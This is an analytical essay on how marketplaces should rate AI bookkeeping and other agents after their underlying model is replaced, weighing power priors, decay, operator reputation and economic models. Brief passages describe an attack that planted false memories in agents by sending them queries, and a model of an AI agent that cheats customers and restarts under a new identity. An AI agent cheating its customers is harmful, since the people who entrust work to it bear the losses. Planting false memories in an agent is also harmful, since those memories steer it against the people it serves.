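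The operator can also run both models side by side. The old one keeps preparing the real returns while the new one works from the same statements without filing anything. An accountant then checks the jobs where the models disagree, plus a sample of the rest in case both are wrong. This adds a second set of model fees and works only while the old model is available. OpenAI gave Codex subscribers a month's notice for GPT-5.4. At twenty jobs a week, that would allow fewer than ninety comparisons, which is enough for the 95% standard but not the 99% one.

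If the new model passes, the marketplace can restore the agent's standing on the day of the swap. An urgent security fix can't wait for 298 tests, but the operator can install it immediately and have a human approve every entry and filing until the tests are finished. *Deliberative Curation* similarly limits newcomers to low-stakes topics at first. During testing, the listing should mark the current model as untested rather than show a zero or middling score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) requires more generally that users be able to tell an unrated service from an average one. Past incidents should stay visible throughout, or a bad operator could erase them by swapping models.

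Quick testing also gives operators less reason to hide a model swap. Suppose an operator would lose $5,000 of business by announcing a swap and slowly earning new ratings, but would lose $20,000 if customers discovered a hidden one. Hiding the swap pays on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If a quick test cuts the loss from announcing it to $500, hiding it pays only if that chance is below 2.5%.

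Mittal states the general condition as *c* > *g*, where *g* is what an operator gains by overstating an agent's reliability and *c* is what it costs to keep up the pretence. The threat to reputation adds roughly this amount to *c*:

δ / (1 − δ) × *p* × *g*

Here *p* is the chance of detection in each period, and δ is how much the operator values next period's income relative to this period's. With δ at 0.9, the threat alone outweighs the gain once *p* exceeds about 11%. If *p* is zero, the threat adds nothing, however good the agent's reputation.

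The hard part is raising *p*. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same temptation among model providers, who could secretly answer with a cheaper model, and cites research that found such substitution hard to detect from the responses alone. The expiry rule therefore needs independent evidence of which model ran, such as a signed statement from the provider or an identifier cryptographically bound to the agent's configuration. Without it, only operators who honestly reported a swap would lose their ratings.

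## The view that part of the old record should count

On the middle view, a model swap should reduce the weight of the old record without erasing it. Some of the bookkeeping agent's thousand good jobs depended little on its old model, because the harness blocked duplicate payments, the stored notes listed which shop pays its rent quarterly, and the owners read every return before approving it. Other jobs, such as booking the builder's invoice, depended on the model's judgement. The view is appealing because a full reset can discourage operators from upgrading, and full carry-over requires customers to trust a new model based on its predecessor's results.

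### Splitting the record

An operator with good logs can sort past failures by cause. If a job failed because a login expired, the failure is evidence about the link to the accounting software and stays relevant after the model is replaced. So does the fact that a payment limit written in code held for a thousand jobs. The operator can't sort customer ratings this way, because a shop owner who leaves one star rarely knows which part of the agent failed.

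How well human review works depends on the model. Suppose the old model made mistakes in 10% of jobs and the owners caught four out of five, so that 2% of jobs went out wrong. A new model might make mistakes just as often, but if they are more plausible, the owners might catch only half. Then 5% of jobs would go out wrong, although nobody changed the review step. An unchanged part deserves full credit only if it works equally well with the new model's output.

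Another option is to split the record by type of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of job, such as debugging or security audits. Recent results and results from rigorous checks count for more. In the paper's example, a customer wants a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten audits, which were checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits, and experts who reviewed the audits found 85% of them successful. The newer agent ranks higher for this job when the cards are used, though a single score would probably put the first agent ahead.

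This design is conceptual and untested. It gives an agent's debugging record no weight in the choice of an auditor, which is probably too strict, since finding bugs and finding security holes require some of the same skills. Splitting the record also leaves less evidence on each card. If an agent succeeds in about 85% of thirty audits, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95%.

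The cards sort evidence by task, but a marketplace would still need a rule for how much each card counts after a model swap. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they reuse control groups from several earlier trials. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a method that gives each earlier control group its own weight between 0 and 1. If tests showed that the old and new models differed mainly on tax, the bookkeeping agent's card for bank reconciliation could keep half its weight and its card for sales tax a twentieth.

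### How to weight old outcomes

The usual starting point is the formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online traders. With *r* successes and *s* failures:

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A trader's score is the average of the Beta distribution that starts from the uniform prior. A newcomer scores 0.5, and a trader with seven successes and one failure scores 0.8. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that this method assumes each party's chance of success never changes, but replacing an agent's underlying model can change that chance suddenly.

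Statisticians can relax it with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1. If θ is the true success rate, the likelihood of *r*₀ old successes and *s*₀ old failures is proportional to θ^*r*₀ (1 − θ)^*s*₀. Raising this to the power *w* multiplies both exponents by *w*, so the old record counts as if it contained *wr*₀ successes and *ws*₀ failures. With *r*₁ successes and *s*₁ failures under the new model, the score becomes:

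score = (*wr*₀ + *r*₁ + 1) / (*w*(*r*₀ + *s*₀) + *r*₁ + *s*₁ + 2)

A weight of 1 carries over the whole old record, and a weight of 0 resets it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent made no serious errors under its old model, but the owners had to correct something in 20 of its 1,000 jobs. If those 20 count as failures, the old record is 980 successes and 20 failures. The new model then has 45 successes and 5 failures.

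| Weight of old record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (980 + 45 + 1) / (1,000 + 50 + 2) = 1,026 / 1,052 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | (98 + 45 + 1) / (100 + 50 + 2) = 144 / 152 | 0.947 |
| 0 | (0 + 45 + 1) / (0 + 50 + 2) = 46 / 52 | 0.885 |

The agent scored 0.979 before the swap, and the new model then failed five of fifty jobs. With full carry-over, the score falls only to 0.975. That is hard to defend, because a model that was still right 98% of the time would fail five or more jobs out of fifty only about three times in a thousand.

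The weight also determines how long a worse model can live off its predecessor's results. Suppose customers avoid agents that score below 0.95, and the new model fails 10% of the time. After *n* new jobs it has on average 0.9*n* successes, so the expected score reaches the threshold when:

(980*w* + 0.9*n* + 1) / (1,000*w* + *n* + 2) = 0.95

Multiplying out gives 980*w* + 0.9*n* + 1 = 950*w* + 0.95*n* + 1.9, and therefore:

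*n* = 600*w* − 18

With full carry-over, the score takes about 582 jobs to fall below 0.95, which is 29 weeks at twenty jobs a week. Customers would have had about 58 failed jobs by then. With a weight of 0.1, the score takes about 42 jobs, or two weeks, and customers would have had about four failed jobs.

Discounts also accumulate over repeated model changes. Suppose the operator replaces the model every ten weeks, after 200 jobs each time, and multiplies the existing record by a weight *w* at each swap. Just before each swap, the agent's record eventually levels off at the equivalent of 200 / (1 − *w*) jobs. A weight of 0.1 gives 222 and a weight of 0.5 gives 400. To maintain the equivalent of a thousand jobs, the agent would need a weight of 0.8 at every swap, and few new models could justify a weight that high.

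### Windows, decay and wider uncertainty

Some systems continually reduce the weight of old results, whether or not the model has changed. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a security protocol that calculates an agent's Beta score from its latest 100 operations. Operations on sensitive information carry more weight, and the agent needs a score above some threshold, for instance 0.98, before it can gain access to more. With that threshold and equal weights, the agent could have at most one failure in its last 100 operations. An agent could still qualify the day after a model swap based on 100 operations by its old model. The published tests compare agents with and without the whole protocol, so they don't show whether 100 is a good window length.

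Jøsang and Ismail use a gentler method, steady decay, which multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor each time a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a job loses half its weight after 69 more jobs, and the whole record never counts for more than about 100 new jobs.

| Rule | Jobs until the expected score falls below 0.95 | Must someone report the swap? | Effect if the model never changes |
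|---|---|---|---|
| Full carry-over | 582 | No | None |
| Weight of 0.1 at the swap | 42 | Yes | None |
| Forgetting factor of 0.99 | 30 | No | Counts for at most about 100 jobs |
| Latest 100 jobs only | 26 | No | Counts for at most 100 jobs |

Windows and decay work even if the operator conceals the swap, but they discard good evidence about agents that haven't changed. A hundred flawless jobs give a score of 101 / 102, or 0.990, so no agent can score higher under a 100-job window.

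*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies decay to evidence about language models that negotiate with one another repeatedly. Its code discounts old evidence after every episode, even if the episode provides no new evidence. Under such a rule, a bookkeeping agent with no work in August would lose standing that month even though its operator had changed nothing.

A single discount suits a single known change better than gradual decay does. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) shows that if behaviour changes once and then stays the same, a gradually shrinking weight does no better than a constant one, because new results dilute the old ones anyway. Discounting the whole record also predicts slightly better than keeping part of it at full weight. Decay is useful if behaviour keeps drifting, as it might when a provider updates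 a model without renaming it. A marketplace could therefore apply one large discount at each declared swap, plus slow decay to guard against undeclared ones.

Chess rating systems take a different approach, in which the score stays the same but becomes less certain. Glickman, in *GLICKO-BOOST*, explains that his Glicko system stores a rating and a "ratings deviation" (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. As time passes, the rating stays where it is while the RD grows, up to a maximum of 350:

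new RD = √(RD² + *c*²)

Here *c* sets how fast uncertainty grows. A larger RD gives new results more weight. In Glickman's worked example, two invented players with similar ratings each score half a point from six games. The player with an RD of 70 loses 54 rating points, while the player with an RD of 200 loses 173.

A marketplace could treat a model swap as chess ratings treat a player's long absence, by increasing the uncertainty in the agent's score all at once. The power prior does nearly the same thing. On the day of the swap, giving the old record a weight of 0.1 lowers the bookkeeping agent's score only from 0.979 to 0.971, but it makes the range of plausible success rates nearly four times as wide. The wider range protects customers only if the listing shows it with the score.

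*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) introduces a later version of the system, in which uncertainty also grows when a player's results are inconsistent with the rating. That could reveal an unreported model swap, but only after the new model had failed some customers.

### A developer's case against inheritance

Mark Proctor, a developer who publishes as mdproctor, considered partial inheritance for a system that scores AI agents and rejected it. He gives each agent an identifier such as "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1", combining the model family, the agent's persona and a major version number. The operator should raise the version number only if the agent ought to earn its reputation again, for instance because it has a completely new role or much looser limits. Changes to its memory or small changes to its prompt don't qualify. When the number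 goes up, the new version starts with a score of 0.5.

Proctor objects to carrying over a fraction of the old score because the fraction has "no objective ground truth". An operator would have to decide whether to reset the score and then how much of it to keep, and Proctor thinks the second decision is harder and more arbitrary. An operator who wants to give the new version a head start can instead write artificial test results into its record, where anyone can inspect them.

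With that exception, Proctor nearly concedes the point. If the operator of the bookkeeping agent wrote 98 successes and 2 failures into the new record, the score after fifty real jobs would be 0.947, the same as with a weight of 0.1. In effect, Proctor rules out only a hidden weight, and he is right to, since customers can't challenge a number they can't see.

His rule also covers only some model swaps. Moving the reviewer from Claude to GPT starts a new record because it changes the first part of the identifier, but moving it from one version of Claude to the next doesn't change the identifier. His examples of changes that do or don't justify a reset don't include such an upgrade. The software can store a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, but this doesn't affect the agent's score. Unless the operator raised the version number, a new Claude model would inherit the whole record.

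### Who sets the weight

An operator with a good record will want the old record to have a high weight. A marketplace that takes a commission may want the same, because popular agents bring in business. The marketplace should therefore set the rule before any particular swap, and publish the weight and the evidence for it beside the score.

There is also a better answer to Proctor's objection than he allowed for. Reznik derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the success rates of the old and new models. The gap between them, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is:

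*D* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀ / *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀) ln((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁))

For a record of *N*₀ jobs that either succeed or fail, the best weight is:

*w* = 1 / (2*N*₀*D* + 1)

If the success rate falls from 98% to 90%, *D* is about 0.051, so the best weight for a thousand old jobs is about 0.01. The record then counts as about ten jobs, and a record of a million jobs would count for hardly more. The weight of 0.1 in the earlier example would be best for a much smaller fall, to about 96.4%. In Reznik's exact calculations for success-or-failure data, the best weight was within 11% of the formula's estimate.

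The formula is hard to apply because it requires the new model's success rate, which is what everyone wants to find out. Reznik treats the gap as an input and argues that a rough estimate of it is enough. By his own approximation, though, a weight ten times too high reduces predictive accuracy nearly five times as much as one ten times too low, so a marketplace that is unsure should choose the lower weight.

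Letting the data choose the weight doesn't solve the problem. Shen (2023) proves in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that with enough data, the weight falls to zero if there is any difference between the old and new data, and that it doesn't settle at 1 even when they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) states the second result in its title. Reznik regards only the second result as a defect, arguing that a long record should have a tiny weight when a difference exists, because a tiny fraction of it can still be worth several jobs.

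A paired test, which runs both models on the same stored jobs, can supply the missing estimate if the accountant marking the answers doesn't know which model produced them. If the jobs differed, the new model could look better just because it received easier work. If the new model fails five of fifty jobs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, and the best weight for the old record could be anywhere from 0.14 down to 0.003. Fifty jobs are too few to set the weight precisely but enough to rule out full carry-over.

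A marketplace needs a default weight for an agent's old record before it has tested the agent on the new model. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines for truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. Many of the scores were in the range where an 8-point fall would be from about 58% to 50%, and a fall of that size would leave a thousand old results counting as fewer than forty. The models were small and most of the tests were non-standard versions, so this is only a rough guide to commercial agents, but it supports a low starting weight. No default will suit every swap. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) found that the same instructions and memory can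 produce a significant change in behaviour with one pair of models and none with another.

### What an average can hide

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a case where a new model fails at a task the old one handled correctly. In one of their examples, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

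Such flips weren't rare in the small models they tested. Each older model solved between 43 and 125 of a set of short programming problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled the rate of exactly correct judgements, but the judgements got worse in 6.7% of cases.

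This matters most when the jobs that the new model does worse are rare and mistakes on them are costly. For example, a second bookkeeping agent might have completed 950 routine entries and 50 sales-tax returns with its old model. A paired test might then show that its new model is better at the entries but much worse at the returns.

| Jobs | Old success rate | New success rate | Best weight | Old jobs count as |
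|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 98.0% | 98.05% | 0.99 | 987 |
| 950 routine entries | 98.1% | 99% | 0.14 | 134 |
| 50 tax returns | 96% | 80% | 0.08 | 4 |

Based on the overall average, the agent should keep almost its whole record. But if a wrong entry costs $20 and a wrong return costs $2,000, the expected cost of failures in a thousand jobs rises from $4,360 to about $20,200 after the model changes. The marketplace would notice this increase only if it calculated a separate weight for each type of job. A random test might also miss it, because a type of job that makes up 1% of the work has about a 60% chance of not appearing among fifty tests. The operator should include extra examples of the jobs where mistakes are most expensive.

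In the table, the old record also gets less weight when the new model is an improvement. The record understates how well the new model handles routine entries, so it is a poor guide to them as well.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. If each tax return counted as a hundred routine entries, in line with its cost, the old model would score 0.96 and the new one 0.83. This would also make it harder to inflate a score by accepting only simple, low-risk work, a tactic that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. But fifty returns would then count as 5,000 observations, which would make the score look far more certain than it is. A marketplace can avoid this by using costs to decide which score a customer sees first and calculating the uncertainty from the real number of jobs.

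Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. No single warning sign identified those questions reliably across tasks and updates, and some of the signs require access to a model's internal workings, which commercial providers don't offer. An operator who has found that the new model is weaker on tax returns can use a cruder rule and send all tax returns to the old model while the provider still offers it.

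## The view that the operator should carry the reputation

If the bookkeeping agent's new model is worse at tax returns, the operator has to decide whether to keep sending those returns to the old model and pay for running both. The operator chose both models, keeps whatever a cheaper model saves, and loses money when customers leave. On this view, the operator's reputation therefore matters most after a model swap.

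An operator's record would contain different facts from an agent's. Suppose the operator tells the shop owners on 1 March that it will change the model on the 15th, and publishes a test in which the new model failed 2% of jobs. By June the owners can compare that figure with the actual failure rate. They can also see how quickly the operator went back to the old model if the new one did badly, and whether it paid for the mistakes. These facts stay relevant at the next model change, because the same operator will handle it.

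### What a quiet switch to a cheaper model earns

Suppose an agent has earned a score of 0.979 with a costly model, and customers pay a premium of $0.50 a task for any agent that scores at least 0.95. Without telling customers, the operator switches to a model that saves $0.40 a task but fails 10% of the time instead of 2%. If the old record carries over in full, the score stays above 0.95 for about 582 tasks, as calculated earlier, and the operator gains 582 × $0.40 = $232.80.

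If the operator returns to the costly model but customers refuse to pay the premium, the lost premium cancels the gain after 466 tasks, or about 23 weeks at twenty tasks a week. If customers start paying the premium again before then, the switch to the cheap model was profitable. If the operator keeps the cheap model, it loses only ten cents a task, the difference between the premium and the saving, and the gain is gone after 2,328 tasks.

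Customers who rely on the score will not withhold the premium for 466 tasks. The score has only just dipped below 0.95, and the costly model succeeds 98% of the time, so on average the score recovers within a job or two. The operator could even give the cheap model three jobs in eight indefinitely, since its overall failure rate would be 5% and its long-run score would settle at about the level that earns the premium. A lasting entry in the operator's own record, recording that it changed models without telling anyone, would be a better punishment for this conduct than a drop in an average.

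Quicker detection makes the switch much less attractive.

| How customers find out | Tasks before they react | Operator's gain | Tasks without the premium that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with full carry-over | 582 | $232.80 | 466 |
| Score with a forgetting factor of 0.99 | 30 | $12.00 | 24 |
| Score from the latest 100 jobs | 26 | $10.40 | 21 |
| Daily check of a signed record of the model | 4 | $1.60 | 4 |

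The operator's gain is also small compared with the harm to customers. Over 582 tasks, the cheap model causes about 47 extra failures. If each costs a shop owner $20, customers lose about $930, four times what the operator saves. A promise to refund $5 for every failed job would remove the temptation to use the cheap model, because eight extra failures per hundred jobs would cost the operator the $40 that the model saves.

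Attaching the reputation to the operator can strengthen the penalty. If an operator cheats with one of its ten similar agents and customers of all ten withhold the premium, the lost premiums cancel the gain after only 47 tasks per agent. But an operator that switches all ten at once gains ten times as much, so cancelling the gain again takes 466 tasks per agent.

### Why a name can discipline its owner

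*Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), by the economist David Kreps, gives the classic account of how a firm can hold a reputation separate from that of its people. In his model, a customer decides whether to trust a supplier, who then either honours that trust or exploits it. A supplier who will never need another customer does best by exploiting it, so nobody should trust him. Kreps solves this by letting each supplier buy the firm's name from his predecessor and sell it when he retires. If customers trust only a name that nobody has abused, every owner has a reason to protect it.

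For example, an operator that plans to close in six months has about 520 jobs left, and the cheap model would save it $208. If the resulting bad ratings would cut the sale price of the business by more than $208, the operator is better off keeping the good model.

In Kreps's account, customers needn't know who currently owns the name, but they must find out when an owner abuses it, and there must always be another possible buyer. If everyone knows who the last owner will be, that owner can't sell the name and will exploit his customers. The name is then worthless to him, so his predecessor has no reason to protect it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so customers can't trust any of them. Even with no last owner, the name is valuable only if customers expect it to be.

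Kreps's owners differ only in when they own the name. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) lets them differ in quality. In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can't see the name change hands. People always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. If only good operators bought well-rated names, customers would trust those names completely. A bad operator, which can't earn such a rating by its own work, would then have a strong reason to buy one.

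Economists disagree about whether this trade does any good. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, argues that saleable names keep owners working hard as they approach retirement, and that society can be worse off if customers see the sales. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with a limited number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names never improved outcomes and sometimes worsened them. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* finds that good owners are more likely to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what a reputation earns them while they work.

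In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson ask which owners would buy which names. In their model, firms are either "competent", meaning they can choose to make an effort, or "inept", meaning they can't. Effort makes a good result more likely. Customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect based on the firm's history, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Occasionally a firm leaves the market and a new owner takes over its reputation.

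For an agent's operator, effort could mean testing each new model properly. Suppose jobs succeed 98% of the time with testing and 90% without. If customers think the operator is a competent one that tests its models with probability μ, then after one failed job they should lower that probability to:

μ′ = 0.02μ / (0.02μ + 0.10(1 − μ))

If customers put the probability at 0.999, one failure lowers it only to 0.995, so the operator could skip the tests and lose very little at first. But if they suspect that the business may have changed hands without their knowledge, and so never go above 0.99, one failure lowers the probability to 0.952, a fall nearly ten times as large. A little doubt about who owns the business can therefore keep its owner careful.

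The same uncertainty attracts inept buyers. Mailath and Samuelson find that a competent firm is most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. An inept firm does better by buying a very good reputation and letting it decline, or by buying a poor one cheaply. A shop owner therefore has most reason to worry when a highly rated agent quietly changes hands.

A model can't bid for a name, so these results don't transfer directly to model swaps. The operator chooses the model, and it still has its business to lose after a swap. In terms of incentives, that makes a swap less worrying than a sale, but it gives no assurance that the new model is competent.

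### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

A valuable reputation can also let its owner steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can abandon its identity and start again under another. Whoever controls the agent decides in each period whether to work honestly or cheat.

The agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1: its score *F*, and the depth *M* of the record behind the score. Together they determine how much work customers entrust to it. In the numerical examples, that volume is:

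*v* = √(*FM*)

An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of work and pays for the quality it provides. A cheating agent takes a share θ of what customers have entrusted to it, pays a re-entry cost, and starts again with almost no reputation. In the baseline, *f* is 0.06, θ is 0.7, the re-entry cost is 0.05, and a new identity starts with *F* and *M* both at 0.01.

A better reputation brings in more future fees, but also more money to take today. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is larger when reputations change very slowly. With no deposit at stake, cheating becomes more tempting as reputation grows if:

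θ > *f* / (1 − β)

Here β is the value of next period's income relative to this period's, and it is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. The right-hand side is today's value of all the honest fees that one unit of work per period would bring. If β is 0.9, this value is 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If β is 0.95, the value rises to 1.2 and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

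With the baseline numbers, the formula implies that an agent with β = 0.9 will cheat once it handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume, while an agent with β = 0.95 will never cheat. A busy bookkeeping agent may therefore be safer than one that handles a few large payments a year, even if both have excellent ratings.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. If β is 0.9 and locking up the money costs 3% of the deposit each period, a deposit worth 10% of the work is enough to prevent cheating in the slow-moving case. But larger deposits make honest work less profitable, and an agent that stays honest then provides the same or lower quality.

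That last result comes from a separate analysis of agents that never cheat, which is closer to the case of the cheaper model. In it, agents have more reason to provide good quality as their record gets longer but less as their score rises, because further good ratings would bring in little extra work. An operator with a nearly perfect score has the same reason to try a cheaper model.

Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when an agent that was caught had to start again with almost no reputation than when it kept its old identity and part of its reputation. This supports a severe loss of reputation for cheating, whatever name the agent uses afterwards. If the record belongs to the operator, the operator can't escape it by switching to a new agent.

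The paper contains no market data, and its analysis doesn't include a change of the underlying model. The cheating it considers is mostly outright theft, which customers notice much sooner than slightly worse bookkeeping. The figures show how the incentives can reverse, but they aren't estimates of how often real operators will cheat.

### A company run by AI systems

An operator's reputation is useful only if customers can tell which operator an agent belongs to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an AI system's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into lasting agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves.

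They think the law needs both. They compare an AI agent to a violent shop employee. Fining the employer may improve its hiring, but the employee knows his own plans and can most easily stop himself. Operators likewise can't foresee every decision an agent makes. But punishing an AI system works only if the penalty affects whatever has the goals, and it is hard to say what that is when an agent can copy itself, delegate to other companies' models and have its own model replaced.

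They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Like an ordinary corporation, it would continue to exist even if every part of it changed. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's corporate-law site, adds that founders would have to disclose the human owners and that any change of owner would go on public record.

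The bookkeeping agent's operator could set up such a company and give an AI manager its master key, a secret code for signing the company's actions. The manager could issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to read bank statements but not make payments, while another might be allowed to spend up to $100. Banks and customers would check the signature before accepting an action. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back through the manager to the company and its owners.

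This would provide thin identity even after a model swap, because the new model would act for the same company and the same disclosed owners. Thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so a manager would share control only with systems whose goals it trusted. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. The surviving companies would behave like single agents with coherent goals and take care to avoid paying damages.

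Even if that is right, it gives a customer little help just after a swap. The new model may have every incentive to protect the company's money and still misread a builder's invoice. A signature proves that the company authorised an entry, and the customer "need not know or care" which AI system made it. That is enough to assign responsibility, but a shop owner who wants to predict the next tax return does care which system will prepare it.

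Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had put into the company, with exceptions for cases such as fraud or inadequate funds. This weakens the claim that an operator always has enough to lose, since someone who has put $500 into an A-corp may not worry much about a $20,000 mistake.

### When the owner changes and the model stays

Selling an agent is a useful test of this view because the operator changes while the model stays the same. If the operator sells the bookkeeping agent to a stranger who changes nothing else, the agent's old jobs still predict its work tomorrow, but they provide no evidence about how the new owner will choose the next model.

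ERC-8107, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, attaches trust to an agent's name. Each agent has a readable name, such as alice.agents.eth, and other agents sign endorsements of that name. When a name changes hands, the new owner inherits every endorsement it has received. The new owner also controls the endorsements the name has given, and so can vouch for other agents with a reputation it didn't earn.

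To limit this danger, the draft recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work last no more than 90 days, and that agents watch for changes in who controls the names they trust. It also warns that no single feed reports all of these changes. A buyer doing twenty jobs a week could complete about 257 jobs in 90 days. If it installed the cheaper model on the first day, it would save about $103 before the last inherited endorsement expired.

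The draft is stricter about names that lapse. If a name such as alice.eth expires and is registered again, the draft advises people to disregard its earlier endorsements, even if the owner is the same. An owner who forgets to renew can therefore lose endorsements that a stranger who bought the name before it expired would keep. Software can easily check whether a name has lapsed, but a lapse is a poor guide to whether anyone's conduct or the agent's work has changed.

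The sale also shows that the operator can't sensibly carry the whole reputation. If it did, the agent would lose its track record on the day of the sale, even though it was still doing the same work in the same way. It makes more sense to split the record, so that the unchanged agent keeps its results and the seller keeps its history of announcing, testing and reversing model swaps. The buyer brings its own history, and if it has none, customers can insist on fresh tests before its first swap.

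Customers can do this only if they know about the sale. Tadelis warns that visible sales can leave society worse off. That is a reason to keep the agent's results when it changes hands, since wiping them would destroy much of what a retiring operator has to sell. But a name can still have value when its sale is visible, because loyal customers can be worth more to a buyer who means to serve them well than to one who means to exploit them.

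### What an operator's record can't show

A careful operator can still install a bad model. The operator's record also grows slowly, by one observation per swap. An operator that changes models every ten weeks needs nearly two years to complete ten swaps. Even if all ten went well, the operator could still have a true rate of bad swaps as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The record may justify somewhat lighter testing of the next model, but it can't replace the tests.

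Customers also can't fairly blame the operator when a provider changes a model without renaming it. But they can judge whether the operator was running regular tests that would reveal the change, and what it did when those tests failed.

Large operators raise a different problem, since one firm may run thousands of agents that do unrelated work. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents that each do the same number of jobs. If 990 of them fail on 1% of their jobs and the other ten, which handle taxes, fail on 20%, the firm's overall failure rate is only 1.19%. That figure hides the bad tax agents, just as one agent's average can hide a type of job it does badly. An operator's score should therefore never be used in place of an agent's own results on a particular kind of job.

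The economist Rasmusen gives another reason for caution. In his model of brands that cover several products, a firm can use its reputation for one product to assure customers of another's quality only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Most operators of bookkeeping agents have competitors, so their reputation in bookkeeping may do little to assure customers that their new legal agent is good. However, a record of hiding model swaps should worry customers of both agents.

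Operators can change their names, too. According to figures cited in *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics*, about 8% of residential plumbing firms in Illinois changed names within one year, compared with about 0.5% a year among listed American companies. Small agent operators are probably more like the plumbing firms than the listed companies. Publicly registering the people behind each firm would make a bad record harder to shed, but someone would have to check the registrations, and registration can't help when nobody can trace an agent to a person or a firm.

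## The view that AI agents cannot hold a reputation

Some agents already have no owner whom a customer could identify. Hu and colleagues give the example of programs on blockchains that control their own money and create further agents. In *Dissociative Identity*, they argue more broadly that no agent built on a language model can hold a reputation of its own, even when everyone knows who operates it.

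Hu and colleagues also think that rating agents does harm. A shop owner who sees a thousand good ratings will give the bookkeeping agent more important work, and regulators who see a rating system in place may feel less pressure to set firmer rules. Hu and colleagues would rather limit what agents can do and monitor them as they work.

### What a reputation needs

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. People observe and rate someone's work, the ratings affect how much work that person gets next, and the fear of losing work encourages better behaviour. Uber, for example, can remove a driver whose rating falls too low, and other drivers learn from his removal. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that the loop needs and four features of language-model agents that prevent those conditions from being met.

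| What the loop has to do | Conditions it needs | Features of agents that defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the party behind the ratings | The same party persists over time; a new identity is costly | Replaceable parts, cheap copying |
| Predict future behaviour | Past behaviour resembles future behaviour; the same parties meet repeatedly; outsiders can observe what happens | Fluid persona, replaceable parts |
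| Correct bad behaviour | Both sides remember past dealings; penalties hurt; others learn from them | Detachable memory, cheap copying |

An agent's parts can be replaced, as when its model is swapped, and a few written lines can change its persona. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic.

An agent's memory is detachable because anything it learns from a bad review has to be stored in a file, which somebody can edit or wipe. Outsiders can tamper with these files too, and one attack planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries. An operator can also delete a disgraced agent and start an identical one within seconds. Humans are different, according to Hu and colleagues, because each has a body that persists, feels pain and can't be easily duplicated.

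They illustrate the difficulty of punishing an agent with an imaginary "virtual jail", in which someone writes in the agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to improve, but the promise disappears when the context is cleared. This argument is a little too pessimistic, because a saved note can preserve a lesson, as Meiklejohn's rule against automatic database routines did. But such a lesson lasts because a person chose to keep it, not because the agent suffered.

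### Keeping the name and changing the model

Replacing an agent's model casts doubt on whether the agent keeps its identity. Hu and colleagues object that current schemes identify a "container", such as a registered name or a digital wallet, without checking the configuration inside it. They reject a popular comparison with aircraft tail numbers because modifying an aircraft leaves physical traces and requires new certification, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model without either.

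They conclude that there is no definite answer to whether the agent is still the same one after its model changes. Zhao and Zhao would disagree, but a shop owner can't learn from either view how the new model will book her invoices.

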